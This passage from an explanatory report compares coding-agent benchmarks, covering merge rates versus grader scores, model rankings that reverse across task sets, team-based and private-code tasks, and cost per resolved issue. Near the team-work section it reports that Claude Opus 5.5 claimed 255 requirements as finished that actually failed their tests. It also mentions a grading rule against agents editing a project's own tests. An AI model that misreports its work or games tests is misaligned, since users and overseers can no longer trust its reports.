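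Suppose an agent's resolved rate on a set of 500 issues rises from 75% to 78%, so it resolves 15 more issues. If maintainers would merge 39% of its passing patches both before and after the rise, about the unadjusted average in METR's study, they would merge about 6 more patches, a gain of 1.2 percentage points. If the share they would merge fell to 37.5%, there would be no gain. METR's study, with about 60 patches per model, could not have detected such a small fall.

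METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than the grader's scores. METR calls this evidence suggestive, and it's too weak to show whether benchmark gains are becoming less useful.

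Merged pull requests can also need later fixes. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 human ones from the same repositories and period. The agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of human pull requests needed one, about 15% of the agents' would. Agents and humans may have taken on different kinds of work, which could account for part of the difference. The agent that wrote the merged work also supplied 69.6% of the fixes to it.

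Reviewers also want things that no hidden test measures. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that their willingness to review an AI-written pull request depended on a limited scope, reasons grounded in the project, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. They didn't reject pull requests simply because AI had written them.

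Benchmark issues are also problems that maintainers have already judged worth fixing, so an agent could resolve every issue in Verified and still waste maintainers' time with code they don't need. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes what happens without that screening at Apache DataFusion, an open-source data-processing project. Open pull requests there rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-written code that is technically correct but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has.

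### A ranking that reverses on other tasks

A higher score on one set of issues may not carry over to other programming work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, change places between sets:

| Set | Tasks | Scaffolds | Fable 5.1 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 | Claude Code and Codex | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | HUD for both | 46.5% | 63.7% |
| Real-SWE | 10 | Claude Code and Codex | 38.8% | 33.8% |

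For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote new change requests for open-source projects. The typical request has 148 words, and the typical reference patch changes 471 lines. Each model ran five times per task. Astra led by 17.2 points, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 22.1, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Fable's lead on Pro V2 is also unlikely to be due to chance. Fable failed 6 issues there and Astra failed 20, which gives *p* below 0.01 even if they had no failures in common.

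Partial credit is one difference between the two tests. An ExpertCrowd-SWE grader has a median of ten weighted criteria, and an attempt earns the weight of each criterion it meets. Failing an essential criterion caps the score, and breaking certain rules, such as editing the project's own tests, reduces it to zero. The reversal remains under all-or-nothing grading, since Astra earned full credit on 23.4% of its attempts and Fable on 8.6%. Removing the caps and zeroes would add 2.9 points to Astra's score and 2.4 to Fable's.

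The two benchmarks also used different scaffolds. On Pro V2, each model ran in its own company's product, Fable in Claude Code and Astra in Codex. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, both ran in a program from the evaluation company HUD, which gave each model the kind of tools its developer provides. Fable may depend on Claude Code more than Astra depends on Codex. But earlier experiments found little difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent with several capable models, so the scaffold probably doesn't explain most of the 17-point gap. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to rerun their tasks with a single shared scaffold, which would partly test this.

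Both models ran at high effort on Pro V2 and at max effort on ExpertCrowd-SWE. This difference could account for some of the reversal, because extra effort helps some models much more than others. Nobody seems to have tested these two models at both settings on either set.

The tasks are probably the main cause. Both models resolve nearly everything in Pro V2, so their order there depends on at most 26 issues. Those issues are weak evidence of how the models handle larger changes from a short request. The Pro V2 fixes were also public before the models came out, whereas the ExpertCrowd-SWE solutions are unpublished, so memorized solutions, if they helped at all, would help more on Pro V2.

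The way Toptal chose its tasks may have put Fable at a disadvantage. The engineers tried each task on Claude Opus 5, and the final set favors tasks that current leading models found hard. Fable, as a related model, could share some of Opus 5's weaknesses. But Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3%, so a bias against Claude models in general can't explain Fable's result.

Fable's score also varied more between attempts at the same task. If only each model's best of five attempts is counted, Astra's lead shrinks from 17.2 points to 4.7. A buyer who could reliably pick the best attempt would see much less difference between the two models than one who uses the first attempt.

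Results for models other than Fable and Astra also change between sets. On DeepSWE, another set of newly written tasks, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score within 0.9 points of two cheaper models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but on ExpertCrowd-SWE the four are up to 34.8 points apart. DeepSWE uses pass-or-fail grading and a simpler scaffold, so this comparison also can't separate the possible causes.

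### Private code and work in teams

An agent's results on public projects may not predict how well it works on a company's own software, which models are less likely to have seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks in private code that the firm licensed from companies. In one task, an agent has to correct the tax on invoices for businesses that each handle tax differently, and file settled sales with an outside tax service.

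Fable's lead over Astra on Real-SWE is consistent with the idea that Fable does better in Claude Code, but the evidence is very limited. Each system attempted each of ten tasks eight times. Fable succeeded on 31 of its 80 attempts and Astra on 27, so the five-point gap comes from four attempts. If most tasks were either always or never solved, each score would have a standard error of about 15 points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. The low scores suggest that these tasks are much harder than Pro V2's, though ten tasks can't represent company software in general.

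*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests whether an agent can find out what to build by working with colleagues. It has 101 assignments in real repositories, each set in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief note and has to gather the requirements from colleagues and company records. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

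*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 8 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7. The average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files, so the assignments are far larger than typical GitHub issues. Large assignments are also harder to complete because the agent must get every part right. If an assignment had six independent parts and an agent got each one right 63% of the time, it would finish only 6% of assignments.

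Poor communication doesn't fully explain the result. When Astra received all the requirements at the start, its share of passed tests rose to about 79%, but the number of assignments it completed stayed at 8. In the six-part example, that rise would have taken the completion rate from 6% to 24%. The extra passes evidently came in assignments where Astra still got something else wrong.

An analysis of Claude Opus 5.5 found problems throughout its work. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait for an answer, it never followed up. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests. A user who trusted those reports would have had to find the mistakes later.

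GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, simulated the colleagues, and real people might have been more or less helpful. Newer models also do better on at least some long assignments. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of 56 simulated workdays, which combine routine duties with a project that depends on colleagues. Thirteen of the 18 models completed less than 20%. These workdays cover general office work, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5.2 could deliver SWE-CoWork's large code changes.

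Coding agents are also weak at making changes across several projects at once. In *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026), the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded on 58.48% of 171 such tasks. The most common failure was an inconsistency between repositories, for example when one project no longer provided what another relied on. Most SWE-bench-style issues involve only one repository, so a higher resolved rate on them provides little evidence about this skill.

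### Cost per resolved issue

The resolved rate leaves out what a system costs to run. A more useful figure for a buyer is:

**cost per resolved issue = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of issues resolved**

The total cost has to include failed attempts, because the buyer pays for them too, and they often cost more than successful ones. In the scaffold comparison on Pro V2 by Dan and colleagues, the typical failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much model output as the typical successful one.

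Suppose a company has 500 issues and can choose between two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved rate | 78% | 76% |
| Cost per attempt | $3 | $1 |
| Total cost | $1,500 | $500 |
| Issues resolved | 390 | 380 |
| Cost per resolved issue | $3.85 | $1.32 |

System A resolves ten more issues for an extra $1,000, or $100 per additional issue. If an engineer can fix each unresolved issue for $60, the total bill is $8,100 with System A and $7,700 with System B, so System B is the better purchase despite scoring two points lower.

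The choice changes if failures are expensive. At $200 for each unresolved issue, System A costs $23,500 in total and System B costs $24,500. The two systems break even when an unresolved issue costs $100, which is the difference in cost per attempt divided by the difference in resolved rate ($2 ÷ 0.02). Review costs don't affect the comparison if reviewers spend the same time on both systems' patches, but messier code would cost more to review.

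Kimi K3, for example, resolved 97.5% of Pro V2 in mini-SWE-agent and 96.0% in Pi, but used about 2.6 million tokens per resolved issue in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. Over the whole set, it resolved ten more issues in mini-SWE-agent and used roughly 830 million more tokens, or 83 million for each additional issue. The difference in score wasn't statistically significant, so the ten extra issues could be due to chance, and a buyer could be paying for about twice as many tokens with no real gain.

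A scaffold that uses fewer tokens with one model may not do so with another. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per resolved issue in all three scaffolds. Token counts also don't determine cost on their own, because providers charge different rates for different models and usually charge less for input stored from an earlier request. In the main Pro V2 runs, Astra cost an average of $2.30 per issue and Gemini 3.8 Flash about $3, although Astra resolved more issues.

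*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a much larger range in token use. Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, only some of which involved fixing bugs. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the scaffold Goose solved 48% of the tasks and OpenCode solved 50%, but Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. The ratio was similar with MiniMax M2.5, though OpenCode's solve rate was 8 percentage points higher than Goose's.

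The true difference may be smaller, because the scaffolds report their token use differently. Goose's figure works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is suspiciously low for an agent that would normally resend its instructions and earlier messages to the model each turn. Goose may not count all of that repeated text, and Vats and Golev mention token accounting as a possible cause of the difference. Comparing the providers' bills would show how much money Goose saves.

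Scaffolds with similar pass rates can also fail in different ways. On these tasks, OpenHands submitted plausible but wrong solutions 14 times across the two models, while Goose never did and more often stopped when stuck. A developer may prefer an agent that gives up, since a wrong solution takes time to check and can cause damage if nobody notices it.

### The case for the resolved rate

Despite these limits, the resolved rate is cheap to measure. The Claude Code runs on Pro V2 cost $2.90 per issue on average, so a run of all 642 issues costs about $1,860, and the grading needs no human reviewers. A team could afford to repeat the run after every important change to its agent. Having maintainers review every patch would be far slower, and few projects could spare them.

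The resolved rate is also more repeatable than human review. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged, whereas the automated grader passes all of them. The grader's rules can be wrong, but they are the same for every system, and other researchers can rerun them on saved patches. The resolved rate is therefore objective in a useful sense, even if it omits much of what maintainers care about.

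The resolved rate has tracked large improvements. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an even chance of completing. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimate rose from 4 to 50 minutes based on the grader's results, and from 2 to 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough, and the improvement looks much larger under the grader, but the newer model is better by both measures.

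A low resolved rate is usually stronger evidence than a high one. Few of the failing patches in METR's check were acceptable, so an agent that passes 20% of a sound set of issues probably won't get fixes for many more than 20% merged without further work. An agent that passes 80% may still write code that maintainers don't want.

A set of issues that the best systems have almost solved can still help developers find faults. Dan and colleagues suggest using Pro V2 to check new versions of an agent. If a new version fails an issue that all recent systems resolve, its developers can investigate that failure before release.
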